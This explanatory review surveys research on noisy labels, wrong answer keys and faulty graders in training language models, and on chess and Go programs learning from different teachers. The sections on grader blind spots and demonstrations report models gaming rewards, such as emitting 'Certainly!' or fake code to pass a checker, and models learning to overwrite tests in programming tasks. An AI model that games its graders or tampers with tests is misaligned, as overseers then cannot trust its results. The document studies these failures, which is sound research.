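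Rolnick, Veit and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Learning is Robust to Massive Label Noise*, trained networks to read handwritten digits with 100 randomly labelled examples for every correctly labelled one. Accuracy stayed above 90 per cent. Random labels fall about equally on all ten digits, so the correct label is still the most common. Out of every 101 labels for images of a 3, about 11 are "3" and each other digit gets about 10. Human errors are rarely spread so evenly, so the experiment does not show how many human errors a network can tolerate.

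In *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, from the same year, Zhang, Bengio and colleagues replaced every label in a standard set of small photographs with a random one. Their networks still learned to match nearly all the training labels, but did no better than chance on new photographs. This is compatible with the result from Rolnick and colleagues, who left a faint pattern in the labels and supplied enough data for networks to find it, because fully random labels have no pattern to find. *A Closer Look at Memorization in Deep Networks* (Arpit, Jastrzębski and colleagues, 2017) added that networks tend to learn patterns shared by many examples before they memorise exceptions, so stopping training early can keep them from memorising many random label errors.

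Later studies replaced random errors with more realistic ones. Wei, Zhu and colleagues (2022), in *Learning with Noisy Labels Revisited*, paid people to relabel the same kind of small photographs. Their mistakes clustered on particular images and posed difficulties that artificial errors had not. But Jiang, Huang and colleagues (2020), in *Beyond Synthetic Noise*, found that wrongly labelled images from web searches did less damage than randomly switched labels.

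### Asking about the facts or about the rule

*Judging Facts, Judging Norms* (Balagopalan, Madras and colleagues, 2023) kept the items the same and changed the question labellers answered. One group looked at photographs of dogs and answered factual questions, such as whether the dog looked aggressive. Another group read a rule against aggressive dogs and said whether each dog broke it. The researchers did the same with a dress code, school meals and online comments.

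The factual answers implied more violations than the judgments made by the rule, so breaking the rule was not only a matter of having the listed features. The average difference between the two sets of labels ranged from 8 per cent for the dress code to 20 per cent for the dogs. Models trained on the factual labels also predicted violations where people judging by the rule would have found none, and they did worst on the items that labellers disagreed about.

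Neither group made a mistake, so checking the factual labels for errors would not have fixed the models. People who apply a rule seem to allow for things that a list of features leaves out. However, the researchers wrote the rules themselves, and the gap may be larger or smaller for trained moderators or judges.

### Graders that misjudge at random

In reinforcement learning, experimenters corrupt the rewards instead of the labels. Rad and colleagues predicted that learning would reverse once wrong answers passed more often than right ones. To test this, they trained a small model from Alibaba's Qwen family on Python problems and flipped the grader's verdicts at chosen rates. Accuracy on problems outside the training set rose or fell as predicted.

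The kind of grading error also mattered. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies of faulty graders, reports that the model scored 20.8 after training with a clean grader. When the pass rates of right and wrong answers were 30 percentage points apart, the model scored 16.0 if the grader mostly erred by rejecting right answers and 14.6 if it mostly erred by accepting wrong ones.

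Rad and colleagues' formula can explain a difference in this direction. Suppose one answer in five is right. A strict grader passes 40 per cent of right answers and 10 per cent of wrong ones, and a lenient grader passes 90 and 60 per cent. Both graders pass right answers 30 percentage points more often than wrong ones. The strict grader passes 16 per cent of all answers and the lenient one 66 per cent, so the lenient grader's scores vary more, with a standard deviation of 0.47 against 0.37. Training divides by the standard deviation, which makes the strict grader's signal about 1.3 times as strong.

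Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026), in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, studied errors that come in groups. They trained Qwen3 8B on 374 short Python problems with three tests each, and measured the share of tests its programs passed on 90 other problems. Training with correct test results raised this share from 49 per cent to 89. The researchers then added errors. Each time a problem came up, there was a fixed probability that they would reverse every test result for that batch of attempts. Reversing up to 20 per cent of batches lowered the final share by less than one point, and reversing 30 per cent lowered it by two, but reversing 40 per cent lowered it substantially.

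Reversing the results of single attempts did more harm than reversing whole batches. With clean results, the model finished at 88.4 per cent. At an error rate of 10 per cent, it finished at 88.3 per cent when whole batches were reversed, 86.3 when single attempts were reversed, and 85.2 when each test result was flipped independently.

This may happen because training scores each program relative to the others in its batch. Suppose all eight programs in a batch are wrong. If the grader reverses all eight grades, every program passes, the scores are equal and the model learns nothing from the batch. If it reverses only one grade, the program that passes gets an adjusted score of +2.65 and the other seven get −0.38, so training strongly reinforces a wrong program.

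These experiments do not establish a safe level of error. At a 20 per cent error rate, the 95 per cent confidence interval ran from a loss of 2.9 points to a gain of 1.8, and most comparisons between kinds of error are based on one or two runs. The errors were also redrawn each time a problem came up, so the grader did not consistently misjudge the same problems.

Other models are less tolerant of incorrect rewards. Gupta and Joshi describe an experiment that reversed the grader's verdicts on 40 per cent of mathematics questions. Qwen2.5-7B still scored 72.0 per cent on a standard test, compared with 75.9 per cent when trained on unaltered verdicts. Meta's Llama-3.1-8B collapsed when only 30 per cent were reversed, although the theory predicts only slower learning. In another study, random flips lowered scores by between 0.2 and 30.7 points, depending largely on the model.

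### The dispute over wrong answer keys

In mathematics, the grader is usually a program that compares the model's final answer with an answer key. If the key is wrong, the grader always rejects the right answer and accepts the wrong one in the key.

Shao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Spurious Rewards*, reported that this hardly mattered. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a Qwen model with extra mathematical training, using several kinds of reward, and tested it on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems. Shao and colleagues gave these gains:

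| What earned the reward | Gain in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Matching the right key | 29.1 |
| Matching the model's own most common answer | 27.1 |
| Matching a wrong key | 24.1 |
| Nothing: rewards were random | 21.4 |
| Giving the answer in the required format | 13.8 |

Zhu and Kang (2026), in *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, checked a random sample of 20 supposedly wrong answer keys and found that eight were right. The keys were answers from Qwen2.5-Math-7B that software had marked as incorrect. Some problems had several valid answers, but the original key listed only one. In other cases, the software had failed to recognise the same answer in a different form.

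Zhu and Kang then had GPT-5 Pro list all the valid answers to each problem, used software and a second model to look for matches among the supposedly wrong keys, and checked samples by hand. They removed 16.4 per cent of the keys, which left 12,769 problems. A final sample of 100 contained no right keys, so probably no more than about 3 per cent of the remaining keys are right.

The model trained with these answer keys scored 9.0 points lower on MATH-500 than one trained with clean keys, and 10.0 and 8.5 points lower on two sets of American competition problems. It did no better than a model rewarded only for putting its answer in a box. In Shao and colleagues' experiment, wrong keys had lowered the score by only 5 points.

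Average test scores fell steadily as the share of wrong keys rose, by 1.5 points at 10 per cent and 9.8 points at 100 per cent. When half the keys were wrong, five modified training methods did not help much, including some designed for noisy rewards and a correction given the true error rate.

Zhu and Kang think that training reinforced the model's existing mistakes. The model earned 149 per cent more reward on the wrong answer keys than on clean ones, because the wrong keys were answers it already tended to give. The trained model also solved fewer problems than the untrained one when each could make several attempts at a problem.

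### Why random rewards seemed to work

Zhu and Kang's correction can't explain the 21.4-point gain from random rewards, because those rewards didn't depend on an answer key. They contained no information about which answer was right, so the gain must have come from something the model could already do or from how the researchers measured it.

One proposed explanation for the gains from random rewards concerns clipping, a limit on how far a single update can change the probability of a word. If the limit is 20 per cent, a word with a probability of 0.1 can rise only to 0.12. A word with a probability of 0.9 never reaches its limit of 1.08, because probabilities cannot exceed 1. The limit therefore holds back unlikely words more than likely ones. *Spurious Rewards* argues that this strengthens habits the model already has, and that one of Qwen's habits, reasoning in the style of computer code,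 happens to help with mathematics. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) instead finds that clipping under random rewards mainly changes how varied the model's answers are. According to Gupta and Joshi, that paper also found gains in models outside the Qwen family and concluded that the clipping effect is too small to explain them.

A second explanation is that Qwen's training data already included the test problems. Given only the first 60 per cent of each problem in MATH-500, Qwen2.5-Math-7B could complete 54.6 per cent of the problems, while Llama-3.1-8B could complete 3.8 per cent. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) therefore repeated the training with newly created arithmetic problems. Correct rewards produced a clear improvement, while random and wrong ones produced little or none.

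The starting score may also have been too low. *Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning in Large Language Models with One Training Example* (2025) reports that about 20 per cent of Qwen2.5-Math-7B's answers on MATH-500 ended in repetition, which can prevent the model from giving a final answer. Training that only stopped the repetition could therefore raise the score without improving the model's mathematics. In the same paper, the untrained model scored between 54.0 and 75.4 per cent depending on the worked examples in its prompt, a range of 21.4 points, which equals the gain from random rewards. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu make a related complaint about several papers, including Shao and colleagues'. They compared the papers' reported scores with official or standardised ones, and argue that reinforcement learning should at least beat a good prompt.

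*Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) provides the most direct evidence about the starting model. It trained two versions of OLMo-2, an openly documented model, on the same answers with the same random rewards, and one version changed more than the other. The paper proposes that random rewards help when the model can already produce useful behaviour in response to the prompt, because some of the random updates will happen to reinforce that behaviour.

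These explanations can all be partly true, and Gupta and Joshi regard the question as open. But the large gain was on one model and one test, and they report that it largely vanished on a competition from 2025, so it isn't good evidence that answer keys are unimportant.

### Which wrong keys do harm

A wrong key can reward a model only if the model produces the matching answer. Yang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Learn to Reason Robustly under Noisy Supervision?*, tested how much this matters. They trained Qwen3-4B on 800 problems and replaced some keys with strings that the model would almost never write. In other runs, they replaced the same share with wrong answers that the model had just given. These are the average scores on six mathematics tests, on which the untrained model scored 24.8:

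| Share of wrong keys | Model never gives the wrong answer | Model does give the wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 44.5 | 38.2 |
| 30% | 38.7 | 37.0 |
| 50% | 36.1 | 35.5 |
| 70% | 36.8 | 35.0 |
| 90% | 36.2 | 21.7 |

Wrong answer keys that none of the model's attempts match act like missing data. With 90 per cent of the keys wrong in this way, the model still had 80 problems with right keys and improved by 11 points. When the wrong keys were the model's own mistakes, training with the same share of wrong keys left it worse than it had started. This was a harsh test because, unlike a fixed answer key, these keys changed during training to reward whatever mistakes the model was currently making.

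Zhu and Kang seemed to find the opposite. When they used random whole numbers from 1 to 1,000 as keys, the model ended up 6.7 to 27.8 points below its starting level, even though it would rarely guess such a number. The likely difference is that none of their keys were right, so training rewarded the model only when it happened to match a wrong key.

In *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?*, Rahman, Shen and colleagues (2026) replaced some answer keys with the model's most frequent wrong answer. This should be among the more harmful choices, but most of their models did about as well with 30 per cent wrong keys as with none. Qwen models kept most of their gains in mathematics and science with up to 70 per cent wrong keys. Llama models began to do worse at 50 per cent, as did Qwen models on puzzles about graphs and grids, which are rare in ordinary training text.

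Rahman and colleagues' result is closer to Zhu and Kang's than the two papers' conclusions suggest. Zhu and Kang also found only a small loss, 1.5 points, when 10 per cent of keys were wrong, but they counted it as damage. Their main result concerns keys that were all wrong. Rahman and colleagues used up to 2,048 problems, so their largest set still had more than 1,400 right keys when 30 per cent were wrong. They also kept only problems that the model had solved at least once in 16 attempts, so it could find the right answer and be rewarded for it.

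A model already trained in the subject needs very few correct labels. In the same study, a small Qwen model with extra mathematical training gained 29.7 points on MATH-500 from just eight problems. This makes the contamination in Shao and colleagues' data look more serious, because if 16.4 per cent of their labels were correct, the model had about 2,500 usable problems.

Llama's training scores, by contrast, rose almost as fast with wrong keys as with right ones, which suggests that it was memorising the keys. On the eight problems, it reached its best training score after 55 steps, compared with 302 for the Qwen model, and gained only 10.8 points. An AI judge also found that Llama's written reasoning often failed to support its final answer, even when the answer was right.

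Two model families differ in many ways, so Rahman and colleagues changed the training of a single Llama model. They trained it further on about 52 billion tokens (words or pieces of words) of mathematical text, then fine-tuned it on 43,500 problems with full written reasoning. After that, it learned well from reinforcement learning even when 70 per cent of the answer keys were wrong. Without the extra text, the same fine-tuning made no meaningful difference at that error rate. Fine-tuning on solutions without the reasoning helped only modestly, even with the extra text. This is good evidence that earlier training affects how much harm wrong keys do, though it comes from one 3-billion-parameter model and one subject.

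### Keys taken from the model's own answers

Some developers train without an answer key and reward whichever answer the model gives most often. The rewards can then be much more accurate than the majority answers used as labels. Gupta and Joshi cite an experiment in which only 37 per cent of the majority answers were right at the start of training, but 92 per cent of the rewards were. When the majority answer is wrong, most other wrong answers differ from it, so the grader still correctly rejects them.

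This protection disappears as the model settles on a few answers. In another experiment, the share of correct rewards fell from about 80 per cent to 48 per cent within 260 steps, while the rewards kept rising. *When Self-Belief Misleads* (2026) tested the cause by removing the wrong majority answers from training. Performance then stayed stable, whereas with those answers included it improved briefly and then deteriorated rapidly.

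The model's majority answer can still help repair a wrong key. When half the keys were wrong, Yang and colleagues found that the majority answers became more accurate early in training, even on problems with wrong keys. They replaced a key whenever the majority answer was stable and becoming more common. With keys that matched the model's own mistakes, this raised the average score from 35.5 to 41.9. When 90 per cent of the keys were wrong, it raised the score only from 21.7 to 25.1, about the model's score before training.

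### Correcting database queries written by people

Experimenters choose artificial errors for convenience, and human errors may have different effects. Zhu and Kang therefore also studied BIRD, a dataset of ordinary questions about databases, each paired with a query that someone wrote to answer it. During training, the grader runs the model's query and the stored one, and rewards the model if the results match.

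The researchers took a random sample of 600 training examples. One researcher proposed a correction to each faulty query, a second checked it, and a third settled the two disagreements. They corrected 372 of the 600, or 62 per cent. They then trained five models, with 32 billion to 685 billion parameters, once on the original sample and once on the corrected one. Each model scored lower when trained on the original sample, by between 5.7 and 12.1 percentage points.

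The test also had errors in almost a third of its 498 queries, so Zhu and Kang used a version that others had corrected.

This result is consistent with the finding that models tolerate 30 per cent wrong keys, because twice as many keys were wrong here. It also shows that wrong keys can harm large models. But Zhu and Kang corrected all the errors together, so the experiment doesn't separate the effect of harmless slips from that of misreadings the model would learn to copy. They again tried a method designed to correct for random errors, but it didn't consistently improve results. Models trained with it scored 5.1 to 16.3 points lower than those trained on the corrected queries.

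### Graders with a blind spot

A blind spot in a grader can let the same trick pass on every problem, whereas a wrong answer key affects only one. In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) built such blind spots into a grader for simple sums, such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756. Because the right answer was always known, they could track both the model's real accuracy and the score it received.

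Rejecting correct answers mostly just slowed the model's learning. When the grader rejected correct answers written in a common mathematical format, the model stopped using that format and then learned normally. When it rejected correct answers written in English, the model learned to answer in Chinese.

Wrong acceptances were more dangerous. One grader accepted any answer containing the word "Certainly". The model learned to begin with "Certainly!" and still did the sum, but because it now passed whether or not its answer was right, its accuracy stalled at 64.3 per cent instead of reaching 85.6. Another grader accepted any answer containing "python". To include the word, the model wrote something that looked like a Python program, followed by an invented result. For the sum above, it gave about −33 instead of 79.637. Its accuracy fell to 0.6 per cent.

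The grader's initial error rate did not predict these outcomes. A blind spot that the model rarely triggered at first could still cause complete collapse. In one comparison, a grader that accepted near misses on only one side of the right answer caused a collapse, while one that accepted them on both sides, and so made more errors, caused only a plateau. The outcomes depended on how often the model produced the accepted pattern at the start and how far answers with that pattern outscored the others. The model did not adopt a trigger word that worked only half the time.

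These were small models doing arithmetic with planted errors, but similar failures occur with graders that nobody has deliberately corrupted. Gupta and Joshi describe a model trained against an AI judge whose scores were easily inflated by the opening words of an answer. By the end, 94 per cent of the model's outputs consisted of the words "Thought Process:". But a grader's blind spot does harm only if the model finds a way to exploit it. A set of Python tests that let some wrong programs through raised training scores by 8.4 points without changing real accuracy, and the wrong programs did not become more common over 800 steps.

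### The same errors in demonstrations

None of these experiments trains the same model on the same wrong answers twice, once as demonstrations to copy and once as the answer key used to assign rewards. That would be the cleanest test of whether the same mistakes affect imitation and reinforcement learning differently.

Gupta and Joshi describe a study in which models could cheat on programming tasks by overwriting the tests. The researchers first fine-tuned six models on demonstrations, only 1.2 per cent of which contained cheating, and then used reinforcement learning to reward the models for passing the tests. Two of the six, both from the Qwen family, began to cheat within 100 steps, and their real performance collapsed. When eight models received reinforcement learning without the fine-tuning, two also learned to cheat, but their real performance only stalled. At its peak, cheating made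 up 80 to 90 per cent of attempts.

Pure imitation of these demonstrations should produce cheating only about 1 per cent of the time. The inherited cheating disappeared when the researchers chose demonstrations by whether the program worked instead of whether it had passed.

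## Chess and Go programs trained on different teachers

In chess and Go, researchers can change who supplies the labels without changing the task. They can label the same position with an amateur's move, a master's move, or a program's recommended move. The rules determine who wins, so the result doesn't depend on anyone's judgment.

McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg (2020), in *Aligning Superhuman AI with Human Behavior*, chose chess to study human decisions partly because programs already play it better than any human, so a program's own weakness doesn't limit which players it can imitate. Chess also has plentiful records, since people ranging from beginners to world champions played more than a billion games online in 2019 alone, with every move stored.

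Each player has a rating. Under the usual formula, called Elo, a player rated $d$ points above an opponent should win this share of the points on average:

$$\frac{1}{1+10^{-d/400}}$$

In the Elo rating system, a player rated 200 points above an opponent is expected to score about 76 per cent, and one rated 400 points above about 91 per cent. Ratings are comparable only among players who share a pool of opponents, so a rating of 2300 may reflect different levels of skill on different websites or in different tournaments.

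### Predicting experts' moves in Go

Go players take turns placing stones on a 19-by-19 board and try to surround territory. Programs were weak at it for decades, largely because nobody could write down what makes a position good. In *Move Evaluation in Go Using Deep Convolutional Neural Networks*, Maddison, Huang and colleagues (2014) tried to learn this from human play. They took 29.4 million positions from games on KGS, an online Go server, and labelled each one with the move the player chose. Their network predicted 55 per cent of moves in games outside the training set, compared with 35 to 39 per cent for some of the strongest earlier programs. One of the researchers, a strong amateur ranked 6 dan, predicted 52 per cent on a random sample, which is within the margin of error of the network's score.

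The network could also play, always choosing the move it rated most likely without looking ahead. It beat GnuGo, a traditional program, in 97 per cent of games. Larger networks were better at both predicting and playing. The smallest predicted 37.5 per cent of moves and won only 3 per cent of its games against GnuGo. But a player can agree with experts on most moves and still lose because of the few where they differ. The 6-dan researcher predicted no more moves than the best network but won every game against GnuGo, and the network won only 11 per cent of its games against Pachi, a program that looked far ahead.

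The KGS games came from players of many ranks, with more games from the lower ranks. A network trained on all the games without knowing the players' ranks would mostly imitate the weaker players. Maddison and colleagues therefore gave the network the player's rank as an extra input. Against a fixed opponent, and with the same parameters each time, the network won 49 per cent of games when the rank was set to 1 dan, 60 per cent at 5 dan and 68 per cent at 9 dan. The rank worked like the technical term in the medical question, which improved the answer by making an expert author more likely.

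### Replacing people's moves with the program's own

AlphaGo, from the company DeepMind, learned first from human games and then from playing against itself, and in 2016 it beat Lee Sedol, the winner of 18 international titles. Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues (2017), in *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, then removed the human games. Their new program, AlphaGo Zero, started with random parameters. For any position, its network outputs a probability $p_a$ for each move $a$ and an estimate $v$ of the result, from −1 for a loss to +1 for a win. Training repeats these steps:

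1. In each position, the program runs a Monte Carlo tree search. It explores 1,600 continuations, favouring moves that the network rates highly or that have led to good positions, and uses the network's estimates to judge where they lead.
2. It turns the number of times it explored each move into a probability $\pi_a$, and uses these probabilities to choose its move.
3. When the game ends, the rules give the result $z$, which is +1 for the winner and −1 for the loser.
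4. Gradient descent adjusts the network to make the following loss smaller.

$$\ell = (z-v)^2 - \sum_a \pi_a \log p_a + c\lVert\theta\rVert^2$$

The first term is squared error with the game's result as the label. The second is cross-entropy with the search's choices as the label. The last term discourages large parameters. Suppose the network gives some move a probability of 30 per cent, but the search finds that it leads to good positions and spends 1,200 of its 1,600 continuations on it. The label for that move is 75 per cent, so training raises the network's probability towards that figure. The improved network guides the next search, which produces better labels.

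For comparison, Silver and colleagues trained a second network of the same design on human games from KGS. They used the same loss, with $\pi_a$ set to 1 for the move the person played and 0 for all others, and gave less weight to the game's result. This network predicted 60.4 per cent of the moves in KGS games left out of its training. It predicted both the moves and the winners of professional games better than the self-play network did, and at first it also played better. But the self-play program overtook it within 24 hours of training and finished much stronger.

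Both networks learned by cross-entropy to reproduce moves that something else had chosen. Describing the result as reinforcement learning beating supervised learning would overlook this similarity. One network learned from the moves of many human players, and the other from moves chosen by a search program. The human games also stayed fixed, while the search improved along with the network it trained and labelled positions that the network itself had reached. The experiment doesn't show how much each of these two differences contributed to the result.

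Leela Chess Zero is an open-source recreation of AlphaZero, the version of AlphaGo Zero that also plays chess. *Chessformer* (2026) trained new networks on a fixed set of games that Leela had already played against itself, so the training was purely supervised. Teachers built on different kinds of network produced students of almost identical strength, and the paper concludes that how well the teacher plays matters far more than the kind of network its search uses.

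A program that supplies its own labels can also go wrong, as the language models did when their rewards came from their own majority answers. AlphaGo Zero had a protection they lacked, because the rules of Go determined each game's result, $z$. If the network overrated a kind of position, it would lose games from such positions and the labels would correct it. Random noise in the search also gave moves the network rated poorly some chance of being tried.

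This freedom let the program depart from human habits. It rediscovered many of the standard corner sequences that professionals play, and later favored previously unknown variations. Training a network to match professionals' moves would penalize such variations as errors.

AlphaGo Zero also won 100 games to 0 against the version of AlphaGo that had defeated Lee Sedol, but the two programs had different networks, so the result is weaker evidence about human teaching than it seems. When Silver and colleagues trained several designs on one fixed set of self-play games, the newer type of network added more than 600 Elo points. Merging two separate networks into one added about 600 more, although the merged network was slightly worse at predicting moves.

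AlphaGo Master is a fairer opponent for AlphaGo Zero because it used the same type of network and the same learning method, but began with training on human games. Master beat top professionals 60–0, so starting from human labels did not limit it to human level once it trained by self-play. AlphaGo Zero beat Master 89–11. But Master also used hand-designed features, so the human games may not explain its defeat.

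Search improves a program's play as well as its training. The fully trained AlphaGo Zero had a rating of 5,185, but its network alone, playing the move it rated most likely, had a rating of only 3,055. A much smaller chess system from *Engineering Efficient Self-Play Chess* (2026) showed a similar gap. It trained from random parameters for two and a half days on one machine with eight graphics processors, and reached 3,251 when it searched 100,000 positions per move but 1,658 without search. In both cases the network had learned part of what its teacher could do but still played much worse than the teacher.

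### Predicting chess players of a given strength

McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg kept AlphaZero's type of network but replaced the self-play games with human ones. They trained nine models, called Maia, each on 12 million games between players in a different narrow rating band, with the bands ranging from 1100 to 1900. That many games is enough for Leela to go from random moves to superhuman play, but the Maia models learned to play like ordinary members of Lichess, the free website that supplied their games.

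The researchers tested the models on about 500,000 positions from each band, leaving out opening moves and moves made in a rush. Each Maia model was most accurate for players near the band it had trained on, usually those one band higher. Across all bands, the models matched between 46 and 53 per cent of human moves. Leela matched at most 46 per cent, and Stockfish, the leading traditional chess program, matched between 33 and 41 per cent.

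Websites offer weakened versions of Stockfish, which look fewer moves ahead, as opponents for amateurs. Weakening it this way did not make it play more like a weak human. Every version predicted the moves of 1900-rated players better than those of 1100-rated players, and the strongest version tested was the best of them at predicting almost everyone. A program and a person can lose equally often while making quite different mistakes. Maia predicted even people's blunders better than Leela did, because it had learned them from its labels.

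Nine separate models can give inconsistent pictures of how people improve. They may predict that players find the right move at one level, miss it at the next and find it again at the level after that. Tang, Jiao and colleagues (2024), in *Maia-2*, trained a single model that takes both players' ratings as inputs, much as Maddison and colleagues had done with ranks in Go. In a random sample of positions, the probability that it gave to the correct move rose steadily with the player's rating in 27 per cent of cases, compared with 1 per cent for the original models. The percentage of human moves that each program matched depended on the players' level:

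| Program | Trained to | Skilled players | Advanced players | Masters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stockfish, strongest version tested | Win | 36.9 | 39.8 | 44.6 |
| Leela, strongest version tested | Win | 40.0 | 44.3 | 47.8 |
| Maia 1100 | Imitate | 51.5 | 49.1 | 45.9 |
| Maia 1900 | Imitate | 48.5 | 52.3 | 53.2 |
| Maia-2 | Imitate | 51.7 | 54.2 | 53.9 |

The Maia models matched more human moves than any other program, but the strongest of them still played worse than its teachers. In *Modeling Strong and Human-Like Gameplay with KL-Regularized Search*, Jacob, Wu and colleagues (2021) report that this model falls hundreds of Elo points short of the 1900-rated players it imitates, while the weakest Maia models, at a low temperature, seem to outplay theirs. They report the same shortfall in Go, where networks trained on masters' games have not got beyond the middle expert ranks on online servers.

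One likely reason is that strong players calculate. The recorded move comes from thinking through what the opponent might do, and a network that produces a move in a single pass has to predict it without calculating. Jacob and colleagues tested this by giving Maia a short search of 50 continuations per move. The share of human moves that the 1900 model matched rose from 53.2 to 54.3 per cent. The benefit was much smaller for the 1100 model, which suggests that weaker players calculate less. With some settings, the version with search won more than 90 per cent of games against the version without it and still matched more human moves.

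McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg had found that search made Maia 5 to 10 percentage points worse at matching people. The two results probably differ because of one setting, which controls how far the search may depart from the network's predictions of human moves. It works much like the penalty $b$ that keeps a chatbot near its starting model. When Jacob and colleagues let the search depart too far, it also matched human moves less often than the network alone did.

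The 1900 model's weakness therefore came at least partly from the network itself, which could not reproduce all the results of good calculation contained in its labels.

### Learning from an engine's evaluations

Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024), in *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, took positions from 10 million human games on Lichess but used Stockfish to label them. They discarded the players' choices of move and had Stockfish estimate the chance of winning after every legal move in every position. The labelling produced 15.3 billion estimates and would have taken one computer about 24 years. They then trained networks to predict these estimates. To play, a network estimates the value of each legal move and picks the highest, without looking further ahead.

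The largest network reached a grandmaster-level rating of 2,895 in fast games against people on Lichess. McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg put the site's mean rating at about 1,525. The network could play so much better than the typical player whose games it trained on because those players provided only its inputs.

The student did not catch up with its actual teacher. Against other programs, it was rated 2,299, while the Stockfish version that produced its labels was rated 2,713. By the Elo formula, a student 414 points behind would score about 8 per cent of the points in a match. Its rating of 2,895 comes from games against people, who resign lost positions and may punish a program's occasional tactical slips less severely, so it is not evidence that the student surpassed Stockfish. Larger networks came closer to the teacher, but Ruoss and colleagues don't know whether size alone would close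 the gap. They think this kind of training is unlikely to produce a student that significantly outperforms its teacher.

The network also learned an odd habit from how its labels recorded forced wins. When Stockfish can force checkmate, it reports the number of moves needed instead of an ordinary evaluation. Ruoss and colleagues recorded all such cases as a 100 per cent chance of winning. These labels were correct, but they gave checkmate in three moves the same value as checkmate in five. The network, which has no memory of its earlier moves, therefore had no basis for choosing the faster win or sticking to one plan. It sometimes made aimless moves in completely winning positions, and occasionally drew or even lost them. To address this, the researchers consulted Stockfish whenever the network rated all of its five best moves above 99 per cent.

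*Beyond Search-Imitation* (2026) identifies another weakness in networks trained on a search program's games. The teacher played those games with search and reached positions typical of a strong player. A student without search makes different moves and soon reaches positions that are rare in its training data, much as Ross and Bagnell described for imitation in general. The paper proposes letting the trained student play against itself and rewarding it for winning, so that it practises on the positions it reaches.

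### Outplaying the players in the data

Ruoss and colleagues replaced human labels with better ones, while Zhang and colleagues kept them and tested whether a model could still become stronger than every player whose games it learned from. They started with about one billion Lichess games and trained three models, using only games by players rated up to 1000, 1300 and 1500, respectively. Each model took a game as text and predicted what came next. The text included who won, but the researchers gave the models no ratings, rules or picture of the board.

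The models then played 300 games each against three levels of Stockfish, and forfeited a game if they failed to produce a legal move in five attempts. At a temperature of 0.001, the models trained on players rated up to 1000 and up to 1300 both reached a rating of about 1500. These two models surpassed their teachers only at low temperatures, as the theory of majority voting predicts. The model trained on players rated up to 1500 did not surpass its teachers at any temperature.

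To find out where the improvement came from, the researchers used Stockfish to evaluate the first model's moves in 100 games. Lowering the temperature from 1 to 0.001 raised the share of positions in which the model played Stockfish's best move from 23 to 30 per cent. Its estimated chance of winning rose by an average of only 2 percentage points per position, but by more than 5 in some. This fits the idea that weak players play reasonably well until they blunder, and that different players blunder in different ways, so choosing the most common move avoids many blunders.

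Zhang and colleagues suggest that the third model failed because its teachers' moves were less varied. They write that a 1000-rated player may be "a noisy 1500 rated player", but that a 1500-rated player is not a noisy version of a 2000-rated one. Moves in the third dataset did vary less, but the researchers could measure this only in positions that occurred more than 100 times. Those positions are mostly openings and endgames, while the blunders that decide amateur games often happen in the middlegame.

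A limit in the network could produce the same pattern. A model of this size that has to work out the position from a list of moves may not get much beyond 1500, whoever its teachers are. But the Maia models, which have a different design and take the board position as input, also surpass weak teachers and fall short of strong ones, so the difficulty of playing from text can't be the whole explanation. Stronger players may make mistakes that are harder to average out, and they also calculate more. The available experiments don't show which matters more.

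These gains come only from removing errors, and a model with a rating of 1500 is still about average for Lichess.

### Facts that most sources get wrong

Chess players' mistakes are partly independent and partly shared, and researchers cannot control the mix. Abreu and colleagues therefore built an artificial world in which they could. They took a network of real facts from Wikidata, an online database, and replaced the names with invented ones so that no model could have seen the facts before. They then created sources that generated short paragraphs about these people and places. They gave each source a random 20 per cent of the true facts and replaced the rest with false ones of the right type, such as the wrong country for someone's birthplace.

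The researchers trained GPT-2, an early language model, on 10 million of these paragraphs and asked it to complete each fact. With 100 sources and a temperature of 0, it was right more than 80 per cent of the time, although each source was right only 20 per cent of the time. At a temperature of 1, its accuracy was close to that of the sources.

The number of sources matters because the right answer has to be more common than any single wrong one. With 100 sources, about 20 give the right answer to a given question, and the other 80 spread their errors over many wrong ones. With only five sources, there is a 74 per cent chance that at most one is right, in which case the right answer is no more common than the wrong ones. As with the mislabelled digits, the errors also have to be spread out. If a question had only three plausible wrong answers, each would come from about 27 of the 100 sources,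 and the model would learn a wrong one.

Abreu and colleagues point out that real people who don't know a subject often share the same misconceptions, so assuming independent errors is optimistic. In a second experiment, they let sources write more about the areas they knew. Each source knew only 1 or 10 per cent of the facts, but the model again became highly accurate when there were enough sources and they kept to their own areas strongly enough. The result depends on sources mostly staying silent about what they don't know.

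### The argument for learning from experience

David Silver, who led the work on AlphaGo Zero, and Richard Sutton, a founder of reinforcement learning, draw a general lesson from games in *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025). They argue that imitating people can reproduce many human abilities but probably can't produce superhuman intelligence in many important subjects, because new theorems and inventions are by definition missing from the data. Their example is a system trained on expert answers 300 years ago, which might have explained a physical problem in Newton's terms and could have gone further only by interacting with the world through experiments.

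Silver and Sutton also argue against what they call human prejudgement, in which an expert scores a proposed action before anyone has tried it, because the system then can't discover a strategy that the expert undervalues. They recommend "grounded" rewards, which measure an action's consequences. People can still provide these rewards, for example by tasting a cake rather than predicting its taste from the recipe.

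Their main example outside games is AlphaProof, which writes mathematical proofs that software can check. It began with around 100,000 human-written proofs, then generated 100 million more through reinforcement learning. It became the first program to reach medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a competition for secondary-school students.

The game experiments partly support this. AlphaGo Zero surpassed a network of the same design trained only to copy human moves. But the rating-capped chess models and the fictional facts show that an imitator can outperform every individual teacher. AlphaGo Master and AlphaProof also began with human examples and went well beyond them, which suggests that human data limit a system mainly when it has nothing else to learn from. In an earlier paper, Silver claimed only that expert data "may impose a ceiling".

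Learning from experience does not guarantee stronger play. *The Weight of Silence* (2026) describes a language model that learned chess by imitation and then received further training, including reinforcement learning. On a set of 100 positions, its share of legal moves rose from 38 to 61 per cent, and its false claims of checkmate fell from 28 to none. But at every stage it found Stockfish's best move only 9 or 10 per cent of the time.

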